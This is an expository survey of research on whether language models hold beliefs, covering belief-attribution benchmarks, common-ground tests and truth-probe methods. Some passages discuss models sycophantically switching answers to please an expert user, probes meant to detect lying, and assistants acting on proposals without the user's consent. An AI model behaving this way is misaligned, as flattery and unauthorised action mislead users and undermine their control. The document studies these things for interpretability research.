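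The published version covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For third-person beliefs, the difference was only 1.6%. The models could evidently represent a person as believing something false, but when that person was the user, they tended to correct the claim instead of answering the question.

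Models' success in the third person may come partly from phrases like "Mary believes." *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a study of 41 open-weight models, found that both models and people attribute false beliefs more readily after "John thinks" than when the text only implies what John knows.

The KaBLE figures are old, since the "newer" models in those results start with GPT-4o, from May 2024. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) reran the first-person task on ten open-weight models, including the Qwen 3.5 family, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The gap in accuracy between true and false claims was 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". The gap also varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B acknowledged about 97% of false beliefs, while a 35-billion-parameter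 Qwen 3.5 model acknowledged only about a third.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the failure to task confusion, in which the model answers whether X is true instead of whether the user believes X. When they added a reminder that the task was not fact-checking, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four common expressions such as "I think". An instruction to check the facts lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

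This is good evidence that the models can often do the task, but the correct answer is always yes, so an instruction that just made models more agreeable would produce the same improvement. The researchers moved "Yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for option A but not a preference for agreeing. Questions whose correct answer is no, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", would settle whether the models are just agreeing, and the researchers leave them to future work.

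### What the speakers have established

Common ground is harder to test than a single speaker's belief because it depends on how the other party responds and can change by implication alone. If someone offers help and hears "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks", the reply implies that Cai needs help. Adding "though they must have gotten around to it by now" cancels that implication.

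*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) collects 271 such cases. A model passed a case if it first favoured the implied proposition and then gave it a lower probability after the cancellation. On examples from real telephone conversations, the best model passed 40% and people passed 72%. On short invented dialogues, the best model passed 76% and people passed 90%.

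Some of the models' successes did not depend on the dialogue. Two models correctly inferred "not all" from "some" in every case even when the researchers removed the conversation. The test also treats the model's probability as a measure of common ground, although the prompt asks whether the proposition is true or false. A model that tracks what the speakers mutually accept would give the same answers as one that only estimates whether Cai still needs help.

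Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, directly asked vision-language models, which process images as well as text, whether two speakers had the same landmark in mind at a given point in a dialogue. In the recorded dialogues they used, one person guides another along a route, and each has a slightly different map. The guide's map might show two parked vans and the follower's only one, so both can say "the parked van" and mean different vans.

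For the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, seeing both maps raised overall accuracy from 61% to 74%. The gain came entirely from cases where the speakers did understand each other. Accuracy fell from 69% to 52% in cases where they had not yet settled what an expression referred to. Written descriptions of the maps had a similar effect, while blank images made the model answer "no" most of the time. The model seems to have treated landmarks that both speakers could see as landmarks they had already agreed on. Geurts said a theory must distinguish information that two people happen to share from common ground. Of the other four models, two shifted the same way, one became more cautious when it saw the maps, and one answered "no" to most cases either way. All five models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

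The most practical test concerns uptake, meaning whether the user accepted what the assistant proposed. In an example from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user. In one history the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without responding. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second. With the full history available, four models acted correctly in both cases in only 3% to 14% of pairs.

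In one set-up based on a Qwen model, the assistant got both halves right in only 13% of pairs, even though it acted without permission on only 26% of the ignored proposals. Much of its shortfall must therefore come from failing to act on proposals that the user had accepted. When Chen and colleagues gave the models each proposal with a note on whether the user had accepted it, the Qwen model still got both halves right in only 34% of pairs, and DeepSeek in 41%. Some of the difficulty is therefore in acting on the record of what was accepted, rather than in reconstructing it.

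### From answers to internal states

The reading-aloud result and the effect of forbidding fact-checking are the best behavioural evidence that many models can distinguish asserting from believing. They don't show how a model does this. The transcript stays in the model's context, so a model asked whether Robin vouched for a claim can work out the answer from her words at that point, without having kept a running record of her commitments. A model might also keep such a record and still fail a test because it answered a different question, as the models that fact-checked the user did.

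Most of these tests also concern other people's words, whereas in the Canberra dialogue the assistant itself made the assertion. A model could correctly explain why Robin's sentence is odd without having separate internal states for what it has said and what it believes, so finding out whether it has them requires looking at its activations.

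## When would a probe count as reading a model's belief?

A classifier trained on enough labelled sentences will usually find a pattern in a model's activations that separates the true sentences from the false ones. Whether that pattern counts as a belief depends on its other properties. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

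| Criterion | What it requires | A test using Australia's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Canberra is the capital" scores high and "Sydney is the capital" scores low |
| Coherence | readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "Canberra is not the capital" scores low |
| Uniformity | the same direction works across subjects | the probe also sorts sentences about chemistry, without retraining |
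| Use | the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output | pushing the activation towards "false" changes where the model sends a tourist who wants to see the national parliament |

The argument for requiring a probe to find mostly accurate beliefs is that beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and mostly true beliefs would. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the researcher to someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder topics, such as monetary policy, for later. False beliefs matter too, but a researcher has to check the probe on easy cases before trusting it on surprising ones.

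Researchers can test a probe for coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a probe's readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model tracked truth in a different way for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read them on a new subject.

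Use is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If a researcher shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses this representation. But true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, so more accurate beliefs don't necessarily make a model's output more truthful.

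A model's well-kept record of what the parties to a conversation treat as settled could meet all four criteria. It would be accurate on well-known facts, because even strangers assume that they share them. It would be mostly coherent, because settling p rules out not-p. It could cover any subject, and the model would use it in choosing what to say next. It would differ from a set of beliefs on questions the conversation hasn't settled. Someone's degrees of belief in p and not-p should add up to 1 even if they have no idea which is true, whereas the record would contain neither p nor not-p.

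How a reading changes over time could tell the two apart more clearly. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E should move from an old degree of belief in q to a new one by the rule

P_new(q) = P_old(q | E)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 of being Australia's capital, and that users are ten times as likely to insist on Sydney if Sydney is the capital. When the user insists, the odds on Canberra fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, and its probability falls to about 0.91. The assistant's apology should lower it no further, because the apology adds no evidence about Australia. The claim that Sydney is the capital, however, enters the common ground only when the assistant apologizes. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss belief change within a conversation but leave open whether any such rule should be a fifth criterion.

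### Directions found without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction using coherence alone. Nobody has to label the sentences. The method takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻), saves the last-token activation of each, and trains a probe p to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

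consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss penalises a probe whose two readings don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that by returning 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss penalises readings near 0.5. It is 0.25 for readings of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the readings towards 0 and 1, however unsure the model may be. Swapping the two readings leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to decide afterwards whether a reading near 1 means "true" or "false".

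Burns and colleagues' probe often judged whether statements were true with over 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models did when asked. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while calling it false. But the probe was only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the decoder-only design that chatbots use.

In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using simple factual sentences and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, which is effectively chance. At one layer, the probe's average reading was 0.99 for sentences without a negation and 0.01 for sentences with one, although only about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues had included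 a step that rescales the activations to hide this cue, but it didn't work here.

This is coherence without accuracy, and the trouble goes beyond one word. For any property P that a sentence might have,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" is exactly as coherent as a probe for "true". Testing more of the laws of probability would rule out some properties, but it would leave many others.

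### The negation objection

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested the opposite approach, in which a researcher labels statements as true or false and trains a probe to predict the labels. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained small neural networks this way on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on the same LLaMA model, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, even though they had not been trained on any sentences from that set. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

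A score below 50% means that the probes often gave a negated sentence the same rating as the original, so they failed on coherence even though they had passed on accuracy. They may have been picking up something like the association between "earth" and "sun", which remains when "not" is added.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated sentences in the training data would probably fix this failure. Their deeper objection is that researchers can only label sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and for those sentences truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by person X". Socially acceptable assertion is close to what a dialogue record would hold, so the objection also covers confusing a model's belief with that record.

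### Finding a direction that the model uses

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to answer the negation objection with cleaner data. They wrote simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and added negated versions. They also included ordinary nonfactual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, in case the probes were detecting plausibility. This control was informative because a plausible statement can be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country.

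Instead of fitting weights by logistic regression, they took the average activation of the true statements and subtracted the average of the false ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

Logistic regression fits the best boundary between the two groups, and its direction tilts to avoid interference from other features of the sentences. The difference of means doesn't tilt this way, so it may be closer to the direction the model uses.

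To find out, they showed the model two Spanish words with translations, each followed by a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and then a third for it to judge. They shifted the activations along a probe's direction and measured

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for false statements after the shift, untouched false statements and untouched true statements respectively. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine true ones.

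| Training sentences | Method | Effect, 13-billion model | Effect, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

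The three methods classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, but on the smaller model the logistic regression directions had far less effect, so an accurate probe hasn't necessarily found a direction the model uses. The last row shows that a direction can also affect the model strongly without reliably separating true sentences from false ones. The plausibility direction strongly shifted the model's verdicts, although probes trained on the same text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false sentences. Part of the explanation may be that plausibility and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish sentences.

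These interventions show use only in a narrow sense, because a record could also supply the verdict requested in the prompt. The umbrella case requires more, because the model has to act on the proposition without being asked whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark also grant that their uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They answered the objection about negation, but the general objection remains unanswered.

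### One truth direction or many?

Marks and Tegmark had already found reason to doubt uniformity. When they plotted activations from the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" sentences separated along the opposite direction to "smaller than" sentences. A probe trained on one kind should therefore get the other kind backwards, which fits the failure reported in *How High Is 0.6?*. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model contains some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, some that work for only one kind, and some in between. On their view, a probe trained on a single kind picks up a mixture of these directions, and earlier researchers were wrong to treat one truth direction and many as the only options.

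Researchers tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. These probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but a probe trained on all the data together did well on everything.

One of the failures involved sycophancy. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any user biography and treated its answers as its true beliefs. They then added a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer, and counted a switch to that answer as a lie. This assumes that the expert's opinion changed only what the model said. If it also changed the belief, there was no lie to detect, and we would expect the factual probes to score poorly. We would expect the same score if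 the probes were reading a record that now contains the user's answer. The probe trained on sycophancy data did detect the switches, so the activations differ somehow when the model has changed its answer, but that difference may not represent falsehood.

In the other failure, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this case, because the user expects false ones. A probe that followed factual truth regardless of the prompt would have ranked almost every pair backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that followed the user's expectations would have scored near 1. The factual probes scored about 0.55, which matches neither pattern, so the prompt seems to have disturbed whatever they were reading.

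The geometry of the probes predicts which ones transfer. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, Ying and colleagues computed

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary along each direction. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions, and weighting by Σ gives the other directions little influence. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between directions. The same comparison suggests that chat training separates sycophancy from other kinds of truth. Factual probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter model before chat training and 0.62 after it.

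The steering results cast some doubt on the idea of a single belief direction. Ying and colleagues isolated a general direction and several specific ones in a smaller Llama model, then measured how far steering along each favoured correct answers over plausible wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along the specific directions raised the log odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general one lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds by roughly 5% and 7%. Still, although the general direction was uniform, steering along it did not favour correct answers, as steering along a belief direction should. This may be because the general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy, since steering along the sycophancy direction lowered the odds even more.

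A probe needs a cut-off along its truth direction to separate true statements from everything else. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how stable this cut-off is. They trained linear probes on sixteen open models, then changed the labels of statements that were neither true nor false and measured how far the cut-off moved. It moved relatively little for well-known fiction and most for fact-like claims about things the models had presumably never encountered, particularly for word definitions. Many claims people make in conversation are also about things the model has never encountered, such as the earlier example in which Greg is a nurse. The model has only the conversation to go on for these claims, and a probe's cut-off seems least dependable for them.

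### Testing all four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria to decoder-only models. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information forward from earlier tokens.

Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, judging by calibrated probes and by how well probes transferred between datasets. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can hold attitudes such as belief. One of these accounts is minimal functionalism, which roughly counts a state as a belief if it plays a basic version of a belief's role.

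This is the most direct evidence so far that models contain something belief-like, and it is considerably more favourable than the failures of 2023. The case would be strongest if a single direction met all four criteria. Ying and colleagues' general direction shows that a direction can meet the uniformity criterion without meeting the use criterion. The tests also don't rule out the rival explanation, because a record could pass them too.

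The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had likewise found that probes on whole-layer activations consistently did worse than probes on head outputs. A head processing an isolated sentence can only carry forward information from earlier words in that sentence, but in a conversation it can also carry forward what the user and the assistant have claimed, so a probe on its output might be especially influenced by those claims.

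### Why would a truth direction form at all?

A language model learns by predicting the next token, without labels for which sentences are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that it could still learn to tell true from false because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. If a page calls the moon landing a hoax, a model will predict the rest better if it assigns more probability to further false claims.

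They built a miniature world to show how this might work. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes but can't tell which kind of example it is reading should give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ. If it can tell, it can be nearly certain in the true examples and spread its bets in the false ones. With many possible attributes, this saves

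H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits on each prediction of a second attribute. The saving is a full bit when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. Even at 0.99, small models learned the distinction. They memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and a linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

The model compares the attribute it has memorised for a subject with the attribute in the text. After reading "France's capital" and "Paris", it adds a representation of the memorised capital to a vector and subtracts one of the capital it read. If the two match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector than if they differ. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges whatever else the short vector contained, including the prediction of the second attribute. Predictions are therefore sharper for true examples, and a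 linear probe can separate true examples from false ones after the rescaling.

A full-sized model, Llama 3 8B, shows some signs of the same pattern. When asked what language someone speaks, it gave the correct answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

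The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker than it looks. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. About 2.1% of event mentions were "certainly false", and two from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotations describe how the text presents an event, so an article that truthfully reports that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event and no false statement. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, not that false statements do.

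A direction learned in this way could encode either of two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an attribute matches what the model has memorised about its subject. This is fairly close to a belief, although "true" in the toy world just means frequent in the training data, so the model would memorise a popular error in the same way. The second is whether the text so far has been reliable. This quantity has to be available when the model reaches the second subject, before the second claim is complete, so it can't be a judgement about that claim.

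A probe trained on isolated sentences could track whether a sentence matches the model's memory, whether the text containing it is reliable, or a blend of both. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" doesn't match the model's memory, and it also makes the text containing it unreliable. To the extent that the probe tracks reliability, a high score in a longer conversation would mean roughly that the sentence fits with a text that has been accurate so far, and a correct sentence after a run of false ones might score low.

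Reliability is a property of the conversation, so it is closer to a record than to a belief. But it holds much less information than any record linguists describe, because it is one value for the whole text and isn't tied to particular propositions or speakers. After the assistant has given in about Sydney, a commitment store would contain that specific claim. The reliability signal would only make the model less confident in correct answers generally, since false examples in the toy world flatten the model's predictions without favouring any particular wrong answer.

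The account also reveals a gap in the usual test of whether a model uses a direction. If the truth direction encodes the reliability of the text, then steering along it makes the model continue as it would after a trustworthy text, and correct answers become more likely. The direction would pass the test without representing a belief about any particular sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as probably one of several, and their miniature world has only one kind of fact, so nobody has shown that large models' truth directions work this way. It is still a serious possibility, and good scores on isolated sentences don't rule it out.

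### Does the word "belief" apply?

Some researchers doubt that a language model could have beliefs, whatever a probe found. In a 2022 paper that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that a bare model only predicts which words follow which, and so does not make judgements. He accepted that a model stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but someone who says that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is speaking figuratively.

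Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument wrongly infers how a system works from what it is trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text, and whether any model does this is an empirical question. The reply seems right, but it only removes an argument against models having beliefs and gives no evidence that they do.

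Shanahan's later position is harder to answer in this way. In a 2023 *Nature* article with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, he proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. For example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, but if you regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object each time that fits its earlier answers. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but none had been chosen. On this view, when the assistant agrees that the capital is Sydney, it is the character who gives in, and it would be a mistake to attribute either the claim or the change of mind to the underlying model.

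The example is persuasive for choices that exist only in the conversation. It is less persuasive for Canberra, because training has given the model definite information that can be right or wrong and that persists when the character changes.

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme, propositional interpretability, that takes the opposite starting point. Researchers describe a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. His central challenge is thought logging, which means keeping a running list of the attitudes that matter in a system's behaviour. He suggests the term "quasi-belief" for those who doubt that such states are real beliefs, so that the research can go ahead while that question stays open.

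Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of belief. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an epistemic view, in which believing something means holding it true, from a functionalist view, in which beliefs are internal maps that guide behaviour. Most work on truth probes assumes the epistemic view. The four criteria combine the two, with accuracy and coherence reflecting the epistemic view and use reflecting the functionalist one.

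Behaviour alone, without any probe, could also justify saying that a model has beliefs. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought models' behaviour was too limited for this, since models only produced text and did no long-term planning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about recent models. It tests whether a single underlying set of beliefs could explain a model's various outputs. Early models were too inconsistent for that description to be much help, but highly capable models were consistent enough for it to predict their behaviour well.

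In the Canberra dialogue, Shanahan's and Chalmers's views differ less in practice than they first appear to. Shanahan can say that the model stores the fact about Canberra while the character it plays says Sydney. Chalmers's thought log might have separate entries for the belief that the capital is Canberra and the belief that the assistant has told the user it is Sydney. Both descriptions need two separate states, and researchers would have to show that a probe returning a single number for "Canberra is the capital" follows one of them.

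## What does a probe read when the context asserts something?

A simple way to start separating the three readings is to run the probe before and after someone asserts something, while the facts stay the same. Telling a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't make it true, so a probe of world truth should return the same score both times. In *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (2026), Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger studied a collaborative dialogue task between two language models. According to Tran, they found that when one model asserts something, the other model's linear encoding of that proposition's truth can change.

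A representation that shifts because someone has spoken can't be tracking only what is true in the world. It could be tracking belief or the dialogue record, and if it tracks the record, the timing of the shift would help show which part. In Farkas and Bruce's model, an assertion joins the speaker's list of commitments at once but enters the common ground only when the listener lets it stand. A probe reading that shifted as soon as the partner spoke would therefore fit a record of the partner's commitments, while one that shifted only after the model agreed would fit common ground.

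### The objection from testimony

Both patterns would also fit a listener who has been persuaded. If a colleague says that the printer is broken, it is usually reasonable to believe her, because she is more likely to say so if it is broken than if it isn't. Likewise, if a model has beliefs at all, it should often come to believe what it is told by a partner who may know more than it does. A shift in the probe's output after an assertion is therefore not evidence that the probe reads a record of what was said rather than a belief, unless the shift has some feature that a change in belief shouldn't have.

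Bayes' rule gives some idea of what would be wrong. After hearing someone assert p, a listener's odds on p should be

odds after = odds before × P(she asserts p | p is true) / P(she asserts p | p is false)

Suppose the last ratio is 10, as in the earlier Canberra example. The other numbers here are invented too.

| What the user asserts | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Greg is a nurse", said of a stranger | 0.50 | 0.91 |
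| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | 0.99 | 0.999 |

If the listener goes along with all three, they are equally part of the common ground. Whether a probe tracks belief or the record therefore makes little difference to the reading we should expect for Greg, but a large difference for Sydney. Most experiments on context use sentences like the one about Greg, with good reason, since the model can't have memorised the answer. The objection is also strongest for these sentences.

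Belief should also depend on who is talking. A listener who knows that the speaker makes things up has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly move, even though the speaker is as committed to what he asserts as anyone else. Even so, a large shift on "Sydney" wouldn't prove that a probe reads a record, since the model might just be gullible. A listener with a ratio of 10,000 would move from 0.01 to 0.99. To answer the objection, an experiment has to vary agreement separately from evidence or measure how much the model trusts the speaker.

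### Premises that should and shouldn't matter

Schouten and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, though they studied inference rather than dialogue. They distinguished two ways a model could use an earlier sentence Q to judge a later sentence H. It could treat Q as true because the text affirms it, or ignore that affirmation and rely on its own estimate of whether Q is true.

The materials came from two existing datasets. In one, the prompt describes a picture the model can't see, such as four children playing in water, and the sentence to judge is that the children are wet. The other uses school science questions. One asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight falls in December or June, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. These premises support "December" and contradict "June".

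Each sentence sits inside a frame that calls it either correct or incorrect. To judge a hypothesis, the researchers ran the model on both versions, took the activations at the answer, and combined the two probe readings:

p(h) = ½ (1 + p(h is "correct") − p(h is "incorrect"))

For example, readings of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.75. They then changed what came before the hypothesis by leaving out the premises, calling them correct or incorrect, swapping them for unrelated premises, or replacing them with random characters. The table uses invented readings to show how the scores for "December" are calculated.

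| Before the hypothesis | Reading | What the researchers compute |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.60 | the baseline |
| both premises, called correct | 0.90 | premise effect: 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| random characters | 0.66 | E1: 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 |
| unrelated premises | 0.72 | E2: 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4 |
| both premises, called incorrect | 0.75 | E3: 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5; E4: 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 |

A supporting premise should raise the probe's reading and a contradicting premise should lower it. A separate score adds up the changes in the wrong direction. Computing it requires the correct labels, unlike E1 to E4, which only check whether a probe's readings are consistent with each other. E1 and E2 should be 0, since neither gibberish nor an irrelevant fact affects the length of the day in December.

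E3 and E4 correspond to the two ways of using a premise. If the model goes by what the text affirms, calling the premises incorrect should remove their support, so the reading should fall back to 0.60 or below. E3 measures how far it stays above that. If the model goes by its own opinion, it knows that New York is in the northern hemisphere whatever the prompt calls correct, so the reading should stay at 0.90. E4 measures how far it departs from that. A probe can't do well on both. Let r be the change from the baseline when the premises are called incorrect, divided by the premise effect. Then

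E3 = max(r, 0) and E4 = |1 − r|, so E3 + E4 ≥ 1

The invented probe in the table, with r = 0.5, is halfway between the two policies.

A low E4 on the science questions would be good evidence that the probe reads belief rather than the record of what was asserted, since the reading would persist despite an explicit denial. A low E3 would be consistent with the probe reading the record, but also with the model believing what it is told. On the picture descriptions, a low E3 is uninformative because the model has never seen the picture, so it has no opinion of its own and believing the description is sensible.

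Schouten and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo models with 7 billion, with and without instruction tuning. The probes' readings generally changed with context, so they can't reflect world truth alone, since December is the right answer in every row of the table. But the readings also often changed with context that should have made no difference, and the kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data, so apparently neither policy describes the readings throughout.

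Neither of the remaining interpretations easily explains the response to irrelevant context. Random characters aren't evidence about daylight, and they don't commit anyone to anything. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes a reliability signal that might explain part of the response, since gibberish or an unrelated fact could change the model's estimate of how trustworthy the text is. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and the probes might just be noisy. In either case, a researcher who finds that an assertion moves a truth reading needs to know how much an irrelevant sentence of the same length would have moved it.

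A probe's training data also matter. The researchers trained some probes on hypotheses with nothing before them and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. Without premises, any difference between a hypothesis called correct and the same one called incorrect must come from what the language model learned in training. With premises, the difference could also come from how each version relates to the text before it. A probe trained with premises could therefore learn "fits what came before" instead of "true", and would then read something like the record because of how it was trained.

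### Moving the premise and watching the hypothesis

Schouten and colleagues steered the premise along the truth direction without changing the text, then measured where the hypothesis fell along the same direction. Pushing the premise towards "true" should move the hypothesis towards "true" if the premise supports it, and towards "false" if the premise contradicts it.

The finding that the direction seems to be one of the causes of the later reading is more informative than the observational scores. A model could in principle judge the hypothesis directly from the earlier words, and the premise's position on the direction could be a by-product that nothing later depends on. In that case, shifting the premise along the direction would not have changed the later reading.

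The direction could carry either beliefs or a record of what the dialogue has established, since both support inferences. After Ana said that the library was open, and that the café was open if the library was, "The café is open" was common ground although nobody had said it. A model that maintained a context set would therefore also need to pass changes from premises to conclusions. The intervention rules out a bare list of the sentences that have appeared, but it doesn't distinguish belief from a properly maintained record. Its effect was also measured with a probe, whereas Marks and Tegmark measured the effect of theirs in the model's answers, so it provides less evidence about whether the direction guides behaviour.

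Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones, but they consider their results valuable regardless of whose beliefs the probes detect.

### Does context move the statement or the direction?

All of these experiments assume that adding context doesn't change the truth direction, so that a change in score means a change in what the model represents about the statement. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) tested this assumption on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SmolLM families. For each statement, it compared the vectors that encode the statement's truth with and without context, measuring the angle θ between them and their relative lengths.

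In early layers, the two vectors were roughly at right angles. They converged in the middle layers. This matters for any probe trained on isolated statements. If its direction lies along the vector without context, then the gap it sees between true and false in context is

gap = |v_context| × cos θ

At 90 degrees the gap is zero, and at 60 degrees the probe measures half of the actual separation. The model might still distinguish true from false as sharply as before, along a direction the probe doesn't measure. If the scores for true and false statements move closer together after a researcher adds an assertion, the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model has become unsure. A sensible precaution is to read from layers where the two vectors have converged, or to train a probe in context and accept the risk that it learns to detect agreement with the context.

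One of the datasets has two versions, in which the context either agrees or conflicts with what the model has stored from training. Adarsh and colleagues found larger changes when the context conflicted. We would expect this whether the probe reads the model's beliefs or a record of what has been asserted. In the table of Bayesian updates, being told something false moved the listener's belief by 0.08, while being told something she already knew moved it by less than 0.01. A record would also change more when "Sydney is the capital" is asserted, because that is new, whereas "Canberra is the capital" was presumed shared all along.

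The study doesn't rule out any of the three readings, because a truth vector can rotate without changing which statements are classified as true. But it undermines the idea that one fixed direction, found on isolated sentences, can work at every layer in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that the classifications themselves can flip over long role-playing conversations.

### Decoding what the text has stated

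Some researchers have instead trained probes on what a text has established. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), an early attempt, treats a text as specifying a set of possible situations, much as Stalnaker does, and tests whether a model's activations encode which propositions hold in them. For example, after a short passage about a chest and a key, a probe might have to recover that the chest is empty and that it does not contain the key. The researchers froze the language model, trained a classifier as the probe on some texts, and tested it on others.

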